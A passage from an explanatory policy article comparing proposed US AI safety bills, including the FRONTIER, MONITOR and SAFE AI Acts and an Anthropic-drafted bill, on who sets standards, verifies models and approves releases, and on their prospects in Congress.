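| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mostly the developer, as there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model |
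| MONITOR Act | In effect the regulator, through its conditions for approval | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks release |

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. Under that version, the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea, argues that this would let testing methods improve faster than a law could. But if developers choose their own verifier, the threat of losing a licence may do little to prevent poor work, as was the case under Gujarat's old system.

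The original bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even Fathom wanted the government to be able to act earlier, and a government that has to wait until a disaster is imminent may act too late.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, changes the burden of proof by barring a company from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approves it. The SAFE AI Act gives more of the work to the government and would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. Such limits could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on improvement, officials would need a way to measure ability, so they would face the same disagreement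 as Pachocki and Kaplan.

Government testers have no sales to protect, but they need enough skilled staff to understand what they see. The FAA struggled with this when it oversaw Boeing. Officials may also want American companies to stay ahead of China, or may favour one company over another.

Developers can also influence the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block a model, and that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

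The figures match those in SB 53, where they define the risks that a developer must plan for, so lowering them would give developers more to do. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to define what the government must show before it can act, and the word "imminent" makes that harder to show. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a politically motivated shutdown, which Anthropic had some reason to fear after June.

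None of the three congressional proposals is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by the start of January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill's supporters would need dozens of Republicans. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer so far. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.
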